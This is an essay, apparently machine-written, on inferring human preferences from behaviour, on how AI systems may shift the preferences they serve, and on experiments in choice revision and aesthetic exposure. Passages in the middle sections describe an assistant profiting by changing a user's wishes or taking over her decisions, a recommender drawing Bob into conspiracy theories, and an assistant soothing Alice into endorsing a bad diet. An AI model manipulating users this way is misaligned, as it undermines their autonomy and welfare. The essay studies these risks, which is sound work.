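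Suppose that k = 1, and that a woman values a meal at a vegetarian cafe at 18 and a doughnut at 10. When she sets out, the cafe is five steps away, and the doughnut shop is three steps away on the same route. The meal is then worth 18/6 = 3 to her and the doughnut 10/4 = 2.5, so she heads for the cafe. When she reaches the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth its full 10, while the meal, still two steps away, is worth 18/3 = 6, so she goes in. An observer who assumes that she is rational apart from slips would count this as further evidence that she prefers doughnuts.

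Evans and colleagues call such a person naive, because she does not foresee that she will give in. A sophisticated person foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Their program assesses many combinations of values, beliefs, impatience and randomness, and gives more weight to those that make the observed route likely. In one test, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and once took a detour to eat at the cafe. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe. A version without impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the detour only as a random error.

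The researchers also asked people to explain the same routes. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe, which is too close to half to show much. The result was clearer in another experiment, where 120 people had already seen the person choose the cafe on earlier trips. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

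The added assumptions make an answer possible again, but one of them is that impatience is an error and the undiscounted values, 18 and 10, are what the woman really wants. Someone who thinks it wise to live for the moment could accept all the same observations and conclude that she prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues tested their program against ordinary people's judgements, and listed finding another way to test it as a priority for later work.

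A system can also assume the wrong bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared systems given a simulated person's actual bias with systems that assumed near-rational choice. The wrong assumption made preferences far harder to infer than the biases did, and some biases made them easier to infer. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because they don't notice a larger one farther ahead. A system that assumes near-rationality infers that the small reward is worth almost as much to them as the large one. A music service could make the same mistake about a listener who plays only pop songs because she has never come across a quartet.

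Later work examines how accurate the assumed model of bias must be. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that tiny errors in the model can be chosen to make the inferred preferences arbitrarily wrong. They also identify conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the preferences grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how far a person's behaviour may depart from each of three standard models before the inferences fail. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error.

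Researchers have also tried having the system learn a person's biases instead of assuming them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports that learning how a person plans could work better than assuming the wrong bias. However, the learning required an approximate model of planning, which reduced performance by much more than the learning improved it. The paper recommends combining data with what is already known about human biases.

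A roughly right model of how a person's wants relate to her behaviour may be good enough, which is encouraging. But Hong and Bhatia measure a model's error against the true relation, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem no amount of behaviour identifies that relation. Every correction computed from data therefore includes a judgement about what counts as a mistake. For example, the woman who scrolled until midnight said the next day that she would have preferred the documentary. A program could explain both her phone's records and her answer by treating the scrolling as weakness, and so recommend the documentary. It could also explain them by treating her answer as an attempt to sound cultured, and so recommend more scrolling.

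### When the preference itself changes

So far, the woman's preferences have stayed the same while an observer tried to infer them. An assistant that talks to her every day may also change them, and it can have a reason to do so.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a formula in an appendix that shows how an assistant can gain by changing a person's wishes. Suppose an assistant can satisfy a woman's present wishes to a value of 5, or can change her so that she wants something very easy to provide. It is 90% confident that her original wishes count, rather than the new ones. After the change, the outcome would be worth 20 by her new wishes and 4 by her original ones. The expected value is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, which is more than 5, so the assistant does better by changing her even though it thinks her new wishes probably don't count. If she is not fully rational, it can also gain by taking over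 her decisions and pursuing her original wishes more efficiently than she does.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a general model of such cases, which they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- a set of states of the world
- a set of cognitive states the person could be in, each written θ, which cover preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they judge things
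- a set of actions the AI system can take
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the system's action
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state

Each of a person's possible selves can rate every action, including actions taken when the person has become a different self. An earlier self can therefore object to an action that would delight a later one.

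In their main example, Bob has no interest in conspiracy theories. In each period a system can show him some or leave him alone. If it shows him some, he is a believer in the next period, and if it leaves him alone, he is his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to being shown conspiracy theories. Believing Bob gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to being shown them. Over two periods the totals are:

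| What the system does | Ordinary Bob's total | Believing Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone twice | 20 | −200 |
| Shows him theories once, in either period | −90 | 0 |
| Shows him theories twice | −200 | 200 |

Each self puts the course that suits its own preferences first and the other self's favourite last. To choose between them, a designer has to decide whose scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so. Applied to these two periods, with Bob starting as his ordinary self, they give:

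| Standard | Whose scores count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self present in each period | Leave him alone (20, against 0 for showing theories twice) |
| Final reward | The self he ends up with | Show him theories twice |
| Initial reward | The self he starts with | Leave him alone |
| Natural shifts | The selves he would have had without the system | Leave him alone |
| Constrained real-time | The present self, but the system may not alter how he would have changed anyway | Leave him alone |
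| Myopic reward | The present self, looking one period ahead | Leave him alone |
| Privileged reward | A self the designers choose | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, none of whom may do worse than if the system had done nothing | Leave him alone |

Most of these results look sensible, but several depend on details. With a third period, real-time reward instead favors showing Bob theories, which gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, over leaving him alone, which gives 30. Carroll and colleagues think recommendation systems trained on engagement come close to using real-time reward. They compare ordinary RLHF to final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

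Initial reward protects Bob only because he doesn't start out believing conspiracy theories. If he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and will pull him back if he loses interest. The paper calls this lock-in. Initial reward can also lead people away from the preferences it is based on. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek badly wants to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. A system that follows his initial preferences encourages him to write, and keeps doing so after he comes to hate it. Natural shifts and myopic reward lead to the same result for Derek.

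ParetoUD avoids harming any self, but often only by doing nothing. Showing Bob theories would take his ordinary self from 20 to −200, and any other intervention would also make that self worse off, so the system must leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no action meets ParetoUD's standard, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

They then give a second example with the same states, actions and scores as Bob's but a different story. Diana is tired, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she does not want to be nudged. Once exercise has energised her, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and will resent it. Because the two examples have the same structure, a standard that protects Bob from conspiracy theories also stops the trainer from nudging Diana. If we think we should listen to ordinary Bob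 and energised Diana, no rule that uses only this structure can give the right answer in both cases. Even complete knowledge of what each self prefers is not enough to tell which change is an improvement.

A critic could object that if ordinary Bob truly dreads becoming a believer, he should give it a score of −1,000, and real-time reward would then protect him for longer. Carroll and colleagues reply that believing Bob could raise his own score too, and each would keep making his score more extreme to outweigh the other's. Adding up their scores also assumes that both use the same scale, as did comparing Oliver's enjoyment before and after his training.

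A better objection is that the model leaves out whatever makes us judge Bob and Diana differently. Carroll and colleagues grant that one could call the model incomplete, but they doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends with changing preferences even without a theory of how to do it.

### Telling education from manipulation

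If we cannot use the scores to tell education from manipulation, we might be able to use how the change happens, such as whether the earlier self consents to it. Callard's music student consents to the class, and Bob would refuse if anyone asked him. But tired Diana would also refuse the nudge, though she may have agreed to it last week when she signed up for the trainer.

Carroll and colleagues describe a similar conflict. Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Enforcing the first instruction means overruling an adult about her own dinner, but if she can withdraw it at any time, it won't protect her when she wants unhealthy food. Their model cannot represent her consent directly, because a reward function scores actions and not the change from one self to another. They suggest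 extending the model to include this.

Consent also does not show that a change in preferences is a correction. Aristotle's pupils are too young to consent, and adults can consent to a process that turns out badly. The cult recruit agreed to attend the first meeting, and Derek would gladly accept help in becoming a poet. Consent is still a good rule, at least among adults, for deciding who may try to change a person.

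We could instead ask whether the later self approves of the change. Most people are glad that someone taught them to read, whatever they thought of the lessons. But successful manipulation also produces approval. In another version of Alice's story, her assistant learns in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. She keeps eating badly, is truly content, and endorses what the assistant did. Her approval is weak evidence because training rewarded the assistant for producing it. Disapproval is stronger evidence. If Derek regrets becoming a poet even after years of encouragement, something has probably gone wrong.

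The cult recruit, who consented at the start and approves at the end, passes both tests. She might fail a test of whether her new preference survives learning how she was persuaded. Suppose believing Bob learns that the system picked his videos because believers watch for longer, and that it left out every rebuttal. If he believed the theories because he thought he had seen a fair sample of the evidence, he has lost his reason. Diana may learn that her trainer nudges people to get them off the couch, but her enjoyment of running never depended on her beliefs about the trainer's motives. This test can therefore separate two cases that were identical in the model.

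The test can be wrong in both directions, though. A bad preference can pass if the influence damaged the judgement that the test relies on. Bob, for example, may decide that the disclosure is part of the conspiracy. Tastes can also pass because they do not rest on reasons. A man who learns that advertising taught him to like a soft drink will probably go on liking it. A good preference can also fail the test. A woman who reads Bourdieu and decides that she loves Bach only because of her upbringing may stop enjoying him, even though the music is no worse.

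The test is harder to cheat if the person learns beforehand what will change her preference, while her earlier judgement is still intact. A music teacher can tell a pupil, "I will play you this quartet every week and show you where the theme returns, because people who listen this way often come to love it." The lessons should work just as well after this explanation. A cult that announced its plan to keep recruits away from their friends until they stopped doubting would lose many of them. This version of the test detects methods that need concealment, but not a teacher who trains pupils to love the worse of two songs and is just as effective when open about it.

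### Constructive Alignment

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a proposal presented at a workshop in January 2026, combines several tests of this kind. Kanwal and Tran start from the claim that interaction partly creates preferences, so an AI system used every day cannot avoid influencing them. They criticise ParetoUD for usually recommending inaction, and want to govern influence instead. In their framework, a system pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints.

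*Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. For example, a system should not help someone earn more for his family in a way that leaves him no time for them. *Reflective endorsement* is the person's approval at the end of a period the designers choose. These two constraints offer little protection by themselves. The assistant that soothed Alice's worries met both, because it ended the conflict between her cravings and her concern for her health, and she endorsed the result.

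*Bounded influence* limits how far a person's preferences may move from what they would have been under some baseline. It caps both the gap at each step and the sum of the gaps. Suppose a pupil's liking for quartets is 20 on a scale of 100. Over three months, an AI tutor would raise it to 27, 36 and 47, and a human tutor would raise it to 25, 30 and 35. If the baseline is the human tutor, the gaps are 2, 6 and 12, for a total of 20. If the baseline is no lessons, her liking stays at 20 and the gaps are 7, 16 and 27, for a total of 50. With a limit of 25 on the total, the AI tutor is acceptable under the first baseline but not the second.

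Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be the right baseline in education. They concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person's existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction. The limit also applies to preference changes in any direction, so it slows a good teacher as much as a propagandist.

The *epistemic integrity* constraint distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's most clearly. It requires that the expected factual error not grow in any belief that shapes a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues combine beliefs and preferences in a single cognitive state, which makes the two stories identical, but Kanwal and Tran represent them separately, so the stories can differ. Conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana about anything. Alice's assistant may also violate the constraint, if it soothed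 her by making her underestimate the risks of her diet. The constraint is related to the test of knowing the cause, but it applies to the beliefs themselves rather than the person's reaction to a disclosure, which helps when her judgement has already suffered. Somebody still has to decide which beliefs are accurate, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where the evidence is thin. They apply the constraint only to factual errors, not to moral disagreements.

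The last constraint, *empowerment under uncertainty*, requires a system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. If an assistant cannot tell whether a pupil would come to love quartets, it should keep both quartets and pop songs in her recommendations.

None of the five constraints requires the earlier self's consent, a surprising omission in a proposal about governing influence. A system could change an adult slowly and honestly, in a way she later endorses, without asking her first. Kanwal and Tran describe their list as one possible set, and they leave others to choose the baseline, the limits and the measures of conflict and error. They have not tested the framework on people, and they accept that someone has to decide which changes count as improvements before the constraints can determine what a system should do.

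That decision is hardest in matters of taste, which often involve no factual error. An AI tutor could lead a pupil from the pop song to Haydn, or from Haydn to the pop song, and satisfy all five constraints equally well. Either change could be just as slow and honest, and leave her just as pleased with the result.

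## Laboratory experiments in which people revise their own choices

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer can separate a person's mistakes from her preferences only by assuming something about what counts as a mistake. Some economists assume that the person can recognize her own mistakes, so they show her two of her choices that conflict and let her decide which one, if either, was wrong.

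The statistician Leonard Savage did this to himself. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he considered two choices that the economist Maurice Allais had invented. One of 100 numbered tickets decides the prize:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
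| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He then noticed that within each pair, both gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. On tickets 1 to 11, Gamble 3 pays the same as Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 pays the same as Gamble 2. Savage was following a choice axiom called the sure-thing principle, which requires people to ignore circumstances in which both options give the same result. He therefore switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

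He could have satisfied the principle equally well by switching to Gamble 2. He could also have defended his original choices, since someone who turns down a guaranteed $500,000 and then draws ticket 1 may regret it for life.

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical choices of this kind, then showed them arguments for and against what they had chosen. Few followed Savage's axiom. Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test with 147 people and real payments in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* (2024), and the violations persisted. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2024) points out that in both studies a systematic violation appeared only after people had considered the arguments. Reflection may have made the regret easier to imagine.

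### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

Unlike these experiments, *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) established beforehand which rules people wanted to obey. The 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, spent about an hour on three tasks and earned about $14 each.

In the first task, subjects saw 18 rules for choosing between lotteries, with coloured circles standing for any lotteries with prizes from $0 to $30. For each rule, a subject decided whether to have it determine her choices or to make them herself. If she accepted transitivity and later picked A over B and B over C, she would get A rather than C. Six rules were standard axioms, six were control axioms that reversed them, and six were meaningless. Under the control version of transitivity, someone who picked A over B and B over C would get C rather than A. Subjects accepted the standard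 axioms about 85% of the time and the control axioms about 11% of the time.

Next, they made 33 choices between lotteries that the researchers had selected to provoke violations of the axioms. Wanting to obey an axiom did not help people obey it. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not accepted it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

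Finally, the subjects saw every conflict between a rule they had accepted and the lotteries they had picked. Suppose a subject has accepted the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which means that removing an option she did not want should not change her choice. She has seen these lotteries, each of which otherwise pays nothing:

- Grey: a 40% chance of $6
- Black: a 20% chance of $10
- White: a 20% chance of $7

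In an experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, subjects choose between lotteries labelled black, grey and white. A subject might pick black when all three are available, but grey when the choice is only between grey and black. White is a decoy that is plainly worse than black and makes black look better by comparison. Her choices conflict with a rule she has adopted, which says that removing an option she didn't pick shouldn't change her choice. The screen shows her the rule with her own choices highlighted, and explains that the rule would have picked something different. She can drop the rule, change either lottery choice, do both, or leave everything alone. The instructions tell her that there are no right answers and that her choices need not agree with the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 18 subjects had a conflict over these lotteries. Fifteen changed their lottery choices to fit the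 rule, three left the conflict in place, and nobody dropped the rule.

Erna, the polite dinner guest, broke the same rule when she took an apple only if there was also an orange. She would probably not have revised her choices, because the orange changed whether taking the apple was rude. Adding a worse lottery to the options on a screen doesn't change the other options in this way.

Across all six axioms, subjects changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47% of 468 conflicts, dropped the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict in 37%. In the rest they did both or made a change that still broke the axiom. The results varied a great deal:

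| Axiom | What it requires | Accepted it | Changed lotteries | Dropped axiom | Left conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | Ignore the removal of an option you did not pick | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | Pick A over C if you pick A over B and B over C | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | Choose the same way when the same choice returns | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
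| Dominance | Pick a lottery that offers better chances at every level of prize | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence | If you pick A over B, pick a mixture of A and C over the same mixture of B and C | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | Ignore a part that two lotteries share, even if it changes in both | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |

Subjects treated the control axioms differently. In 124 conflicts between their choices and these axioms, they changed their lotteries 20% of the time and dropped the rule 35% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that subjects themselves considered about half of their violations of standard axioms to be mistakes.

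Tiredness may partly explain why people left so many conflicts in place. In another version of the experiment, subjects had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of letting a rule choose. The share of conflicts they left alone rose from 33% at their first chance to revise choices under an axiom to 65% at their last.

The results for dominance are a reason not to read too much into a refusal to revise. In one question, lottery A offered an 85% chance of $19, a 5% chance of $16 and a 10% chance of $2. Lottery B offered a 90% chance of $19, a 5% chance of $3 and a 5% chance of $2. People who compare the lotteries line by line see $16 against $3 and pick A. But if we match the outcomes from best to worst, B pays $19 where A pays $16, pays $3 where A pays $2, and is otherwise the same, so anyone who wants more money should take B. Yet of the 55 subjects who had accepted the dominance rule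 and picked A, only 18 switched to B, while 25 kept both the rule and their choice, and 12 dropped the rule. Many of those who stayed with A probably did not follow the explanation.

### Which results held up

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data. The original analysis had counted every conflict separately, which gave extra weight to people who broke many rules. The reanalysis corrected for this and tested each axiom separately. It still found that subjects preferred all six axioms to their opposites, and that accepting an axiom did not help them obey it. But subjects were reliably more willing to change their lottery choices to follow the axiom than to follow its opposite for only two axioms, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

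The evidence against consistency is weak because, although subjects corrected 79% of violations, the comparison is based on only seven conflicts with the control axiom. The evidence on independence is stronger because Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it again online with 500 people. Those participants changed their lottery choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31%.

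Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people in the United States. Participants who had accepted the axiom and then broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the original laboratory data, the figures were 71% and 17%. Inattention may partly explain why the online participants left most violations uncorrected, since 78% accepted the axiom and 51% accepted its opposite, which means that many accepted both.

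Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct violations of simple axioms but struggle to recognise violations of axioms that involve mixtures of lotteries. They also suggest that people who violate the independence axiom may reject it. Someone who rejects an axiom and someone who can't understand it may both leave their choices unchanged, so we can't tell from the revisions which explanation applies.

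Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants also took a test of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Those with below-average scores changed their lottery choices to fit the independence axiom in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%, compared with 27% and 30% for those with above-average scores. The better reasoners therefore sided with the axiom less often, whereas we would expect them to side with it more often if correction were mainly a matter of seeing the logic.

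### Other ways to confront people

Herweg and colleagues redesigned the experiment to give people a fairer chance to reject the axioms. They left out the control axioms, which might make the standard ones look good by comparison, and called the rules "choice assistants". Subjects reviewed all their choices under an axiom together, whether or not these conflicted with it. The lotteries also made possible regrets visible, as in this example:

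| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

The first lottery is better by the dominance axiom, because both offer a 20% chance of €30 but the first offers a 62% chance of at least €9 and the second only 58%. But someone who takes the first has a 20% chance of getting nothing and seeing that she could have had €30. If she dreads that enough, she might knowingly take the second.

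In a later version of the same paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) classified a violation as intentional if the subject ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it, and as a mistake if she ended up accepting the axiom and obeying it. Among 237 subjects at the University of Bonn, about 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional.

This result depends heavily on whom the researchers count. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only by people who had accepted an axiom at the start. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the intentional share fell from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 45% to 13% for dominance. Leaving out people who never accepted an axiom excludes many who may reject it, but including them also counts people who simply prefer to choose for themselves. Subjects also had to click a button marked "Make Changes" before they could revise,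 so someone who had declined an axiom and violated it could count as an intentional violator by doing nothing.

The method of counting does not explain the whole gap, though. Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 subjects the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format and counted only those who had accepted the axiom. These subjects changed their lottery choices in 11% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 36%. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, the figures for the same four axioms were 44% and 14%. The two experiments also used different lotteries, wording and ways of revising, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered most.

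The 2024 version of the paper presents the first task as a question of whether people who break the axioms would want someone rational to choose for them. On average, subjects let an axiom determine their choice 61% of the time, with rates ranging from 83% for dominance to 40% for branch independence. Most of the axioms only extend preferences that the subject has already shown, so accepting one such as transitivity is very different from letting an adviser decide what is worth wanting.

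Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, confronted people with inconsistencies in their choices without showing them any axiom. They suspected that "untutored" choices, made before anyone points out an inconsistency, reflect mistakes as well as attitudes to risk, so an adviser who relied on them might recommend the wrong pension. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, described in several equivalent ways. Students who answered differently when only the description changed saw their conflicting answers and could reconsider. On average, their new choices were more consistent with almost all of the axioms.

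These included independence, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle that Slovic and Tversky's subjects had resisted. People may be more willing to correct a conflict when they can see that two questions are equivalent than when an experimenter argues for a principle. But the students were not playing for real money, and greater consistency does not by itself show that the later investments suited them better.

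### Whether subjects were trying to please

People in experiments often try to do what they think the experimenter wants, and payment is a weak safeguard against this. In the example with the decoy, grey is worth $2.40 on average and black $2.00. Because the experiment paid for only one of more than 50 decisions, a subject who switched from grey to black to please the researchers would give up, on average, a cent or two at most.

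The control axioms are a better safeguard. Subjects who accepted every rule to please the experimenters would have accepted these too, and few in the laboratory did. Nielsen and Rehbeck also let subjects resolve a conflict in either direction or ignore it. When subjects resolved one by changing either their choice of rule or their lottery choices, but not both, they kept the rule 79% of the time for standard axioms and 36% for control axioms.

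But a subject who wanted to look sensible would also accept the standard axioms and reject their opposites. Benjamin and colleagues object that the design gave people a reason to endorse the axioms, which look plausible as general rules, and no reason to reject them. The lower acceptance rates in Bonn fit this objection, as does the online result for independence, where people revised their choices as often to obey the opposite rule as to obey independence.

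However, Slovic and Tversky's subjects mostly kept their choices even after hearing arguments against those choices, so the wish to please the experimenter is not always strong. Herweg and colleagues also cite several studies in which people revisited their choices without seeing any axiom and tended to become more consistent. The wish to please probably inflates the number of corrections but is unlikely to explain all of them.

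### Consistent choices and worthwhile aims

Even a sincere revision only makes a person's choices consistent with each other. The subject with the decoy can obey the rule by picking black both times or grey both times, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one colour over the other. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not design their experiment to test whether revised choices were more cautious or wiser.

The prizes were also all money, so the experiments did not test whether people wanted the right things. They can reveal mistakes and conflicts between preferences, but not whether consistent preferences are good ones, since a pupil who always ranks a pop song above Haydn could satisfy all six axioms.

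## Trials of aesthetic and moral education

Teachers want to change what their students value, and making those values consistent is at most a small part of that. Researchers have looked for such changes in ordinary university classes, using slides of paintings and lessons about eating meat. A course can change a student's opinion of what is good, her conduct, or what she likes without changing the others. Someone might decide that Haydn is a great composer and buy tickets for a season of quartets, but still not enjoy the concerts. In the art experiments, researchers asked people what they liked, while in the ethics experiments they asked for opinions and also tracked conduct.

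### Seeing the same paintings again

People often like something more just because they have encountered it before. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect, and they have found it with polygons, nonsense words and other things that people have little reason to like.

Cutting (2003), a psychologist at Cornell University, suspected that the same effect helps to keep famous paintings famous. He paired 66 pictures, nearly all from the Impressionist collection that the painter Gustave Caillebotte left to the French state, with 66 others, matching each pair by artist, style, subject and approximate date. He and an assistant found 4,232 reproductions of the 132 pictures in 980 books from Cornell's libraries. Adults who saw the pairs tended to prefer the picture that appeared in more books, by 58% to 42% in one study. They were rarely choosing pictures they already knew, since viewers in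 his first study recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures.

Several colleagues suggested to Cutting that adults may prefer the more often reproduced picture because publishers choose the better one and adults can see that it is better. Cutting did not believe this. He also tested children, whose preferences were unrelated to how often the pictures appeared in books. Children have seen fewer reproductions, which fits his view that exposure shapes preference, but they have also had less practice at judging pictures, so the result could fit his colleagues' explanation too.

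Cutting therefore changed how often people saw the paintings. At the start of each of 21 lectures in a course on perception, he showed 12 or 13 slides for about two seconds each, without comment. He used 51 of the pairs, and over the term he showed the lesser-known picture in each pair four times and the better-known one once. In a later class, 116 students saw the pairs side by side and marked the picture they liked better. They chose the better-known one 48% of the time, compared with 57% for students in a study two years earlier who had seen no slides. The better-known picture's share fell in 41 pairs, rose in 9 and stayed the same in one.

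A shift of nine percentage points is modest, but chance is an unlikely explanation when preferences shifted the same way in so many pairs. Cutting argues that the number of showings would have made no difference if the students had been judging quality alone. But Hume, who distrusted first impressions, would have expected it to matter even then. Four glimpses of a neglected Sisley may have helped students notice what is good about it. Since all the pictures were by Caillebotte and seven leading painters of his circle, we can't tell from the experiment whether the students were learning to see the paintings' merits or just getting used to them.

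### Bad paintings

If familiarity is enough to produce liking, people should also come to like bad art when they see it repeatedly. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) tested this with paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one reviewer called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". For good art, they chose little-known pictures by the eminent Victorian painter John Everett Millais that roughly matched Kinkade's in subject and colour.

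*University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013) reports that 57 students saw the paintings in class over seven weeks and then rated how much they liked 60 images on a 10-point scale. *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, a University of Leeds press release, says students saw some of the paintings once and others four or five times. It reports more than 100 participants, including a control group that saw the paintings only when rating them.

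The more often students had seen a painting by Kinkade, the less they liked it. The two universities describe the result for Millais differently. Tennessee's release says that ratings of his paintings did not change significantly, while the one from Leeds says that students liked them more. Both could be true if the rise was small enough to be due to chance, so the fall for Kinkade is the firmer finding.

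Meskin compares the paintings to a badly made ale, which may seem fine at the first sip but is undrinkable after a few glasses. On this view, repeated viewing let the students see how garish the colours were and how hackneyed the imagery was. Hume describes florid beauties that pall in the same way. Meskin and colleagues conclude that the effect of exposure depends on how good the work is. If that is right, experience can correct some of our tastes without anyone telling us which paintings are better.

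In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, Cutting objects that nobody can generalise from Kinkade, a single painter, to all bad art. He asks for at least two bad painters whose work produces similar results and at least two good ones whose work does the same, all from one period. Kinkade worked more than a century after Millais, and his paintings may differ from Millais's in many ways besides quality. Psychologists have long known that people can tire of things they see too often, and perhaps they tire sooner of pictures they can take in at a glance.

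The two painters also differed in fame. Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms* notes that more participants had heard of Millais than of Kinkade. Millais's reputation might have kept his ratings up, but it does not explain why Kinkade's fell with repeated viewing.

Cutting nevertheless accepts that exposure may work differently on bad art. He says that he never denied that quality matters, and that he left it out of his theory because he did not know how to measure it.

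When Meskin, Moore and colleagues planned a follow-up, they saw how difficult it was to measure quality. Their blog post, *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, proposes repeated viewing as a rough test: if people come to like a work less, it is probably bad. The researchers had considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as another example of bad art, but after a while they came to like his paintings more. They dropped him from the follow-up, reasoning that they should have started to like his work less if it was bad.

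This does not affect the earlier result, because the researchers chose Kinkade before the experiment began. But a follow-up that used the same rule would be worthless. Imagine that the effect of exposure is unrelated to quality, and that critics name ten bad painters. With repeated viewing, people come to like five of them more and the other five less. Researchers who drop the first five will then find that exposure always makes people like bad art less.

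Eloyan may really be a good painter, and the researchers may have discovered this by looking at his paintings for longer. But to show that repeated looking reveals which paintings are good, they would need other people to classify the paintings beforehand, and they would have to keep to that classification whatever the result. Otherwise, they would be using judgments formed by repeated looking to test whether repeated looking works.

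### Liking a picture and liking a kind of picture

A pupil who gets used to one Haydn quartet may not have learned to enjoy others. Nanay, in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, points out that the experiments with Impressionists and with Kinkade both tested liking only for pictures that students had seen, so they do not show whether seeing one Sisley landscape makes people like another. Cutting cites an experiment in which people came to like the Chinese characters they had seen and, to a smaller extent, characters they had not. Exposure can therefore make people like similar things they have not seen, at least when those things are simple.

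Nanay suggests that something like this happened to film critics who trained in the 1960s. They saw a great deal of Antonioni and Bergman, and many of them now admire Béla Tarr and Abbas Kiarostami, whose films have similar compositions. He attributes this to familiarity with a style. The critics may equally have learned to see what is good in such films, and we can't tell which happened from their preferences alone.

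Nanay also notes that Cutting's students mostly answered in less than a second. The philosopher Richard Wollheim spent an average of two hours with a painting before judging it, while the critic Clement Greenberg was known for deciding instantly. Nanay thinks that first impressions have some bearing on considered judgements, which seems right. But if a course taught people to look patiently, most of its benefit might come after the first second, and a quick test would miss it.

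Later experiments cast doubt on whether repetition reliably increases liking. Smith (2025), in *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, repeatedly showed people abstract paintings and asked how much they liked them or how moved they felt. Repetition increased neither, and people felt less moved by paintings they had seen three times. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which neither younger nor older adults came to prefer faces they had seen before. Both groups liked younger faces more than older ones, so the method could detect preferences.

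Memory did make a difference in Smith's experiments. People found a painting more moving when it spontaneously reminded them of something in their own lives. Smith recalls seeing *Yellow*, an enormous yellow panel by Anish Kapoor, at the Guggenheim as a child and being reminded of a family walk through a field of sunflowers the day before. That memory helps explain why *Yellow* moved Smith, but it gives nobody else a reason to think better of the work. Being moved by a work is therefore no more reliable a guide to its quality than liking it.

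Thinking about a picture may also affect people's taste more than just seeing it. *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* (2015) reports that people came to like challenging portraits more after repeatedly evaluating them, but not after repeatedly seeing them without evaluation. Evaluating the portraits is closer to what happens in an art class, where a teacher asks pupils to look at a picture and form a view of it. But liking a challenging portrait more is an improvement only if the portrait deserves it.

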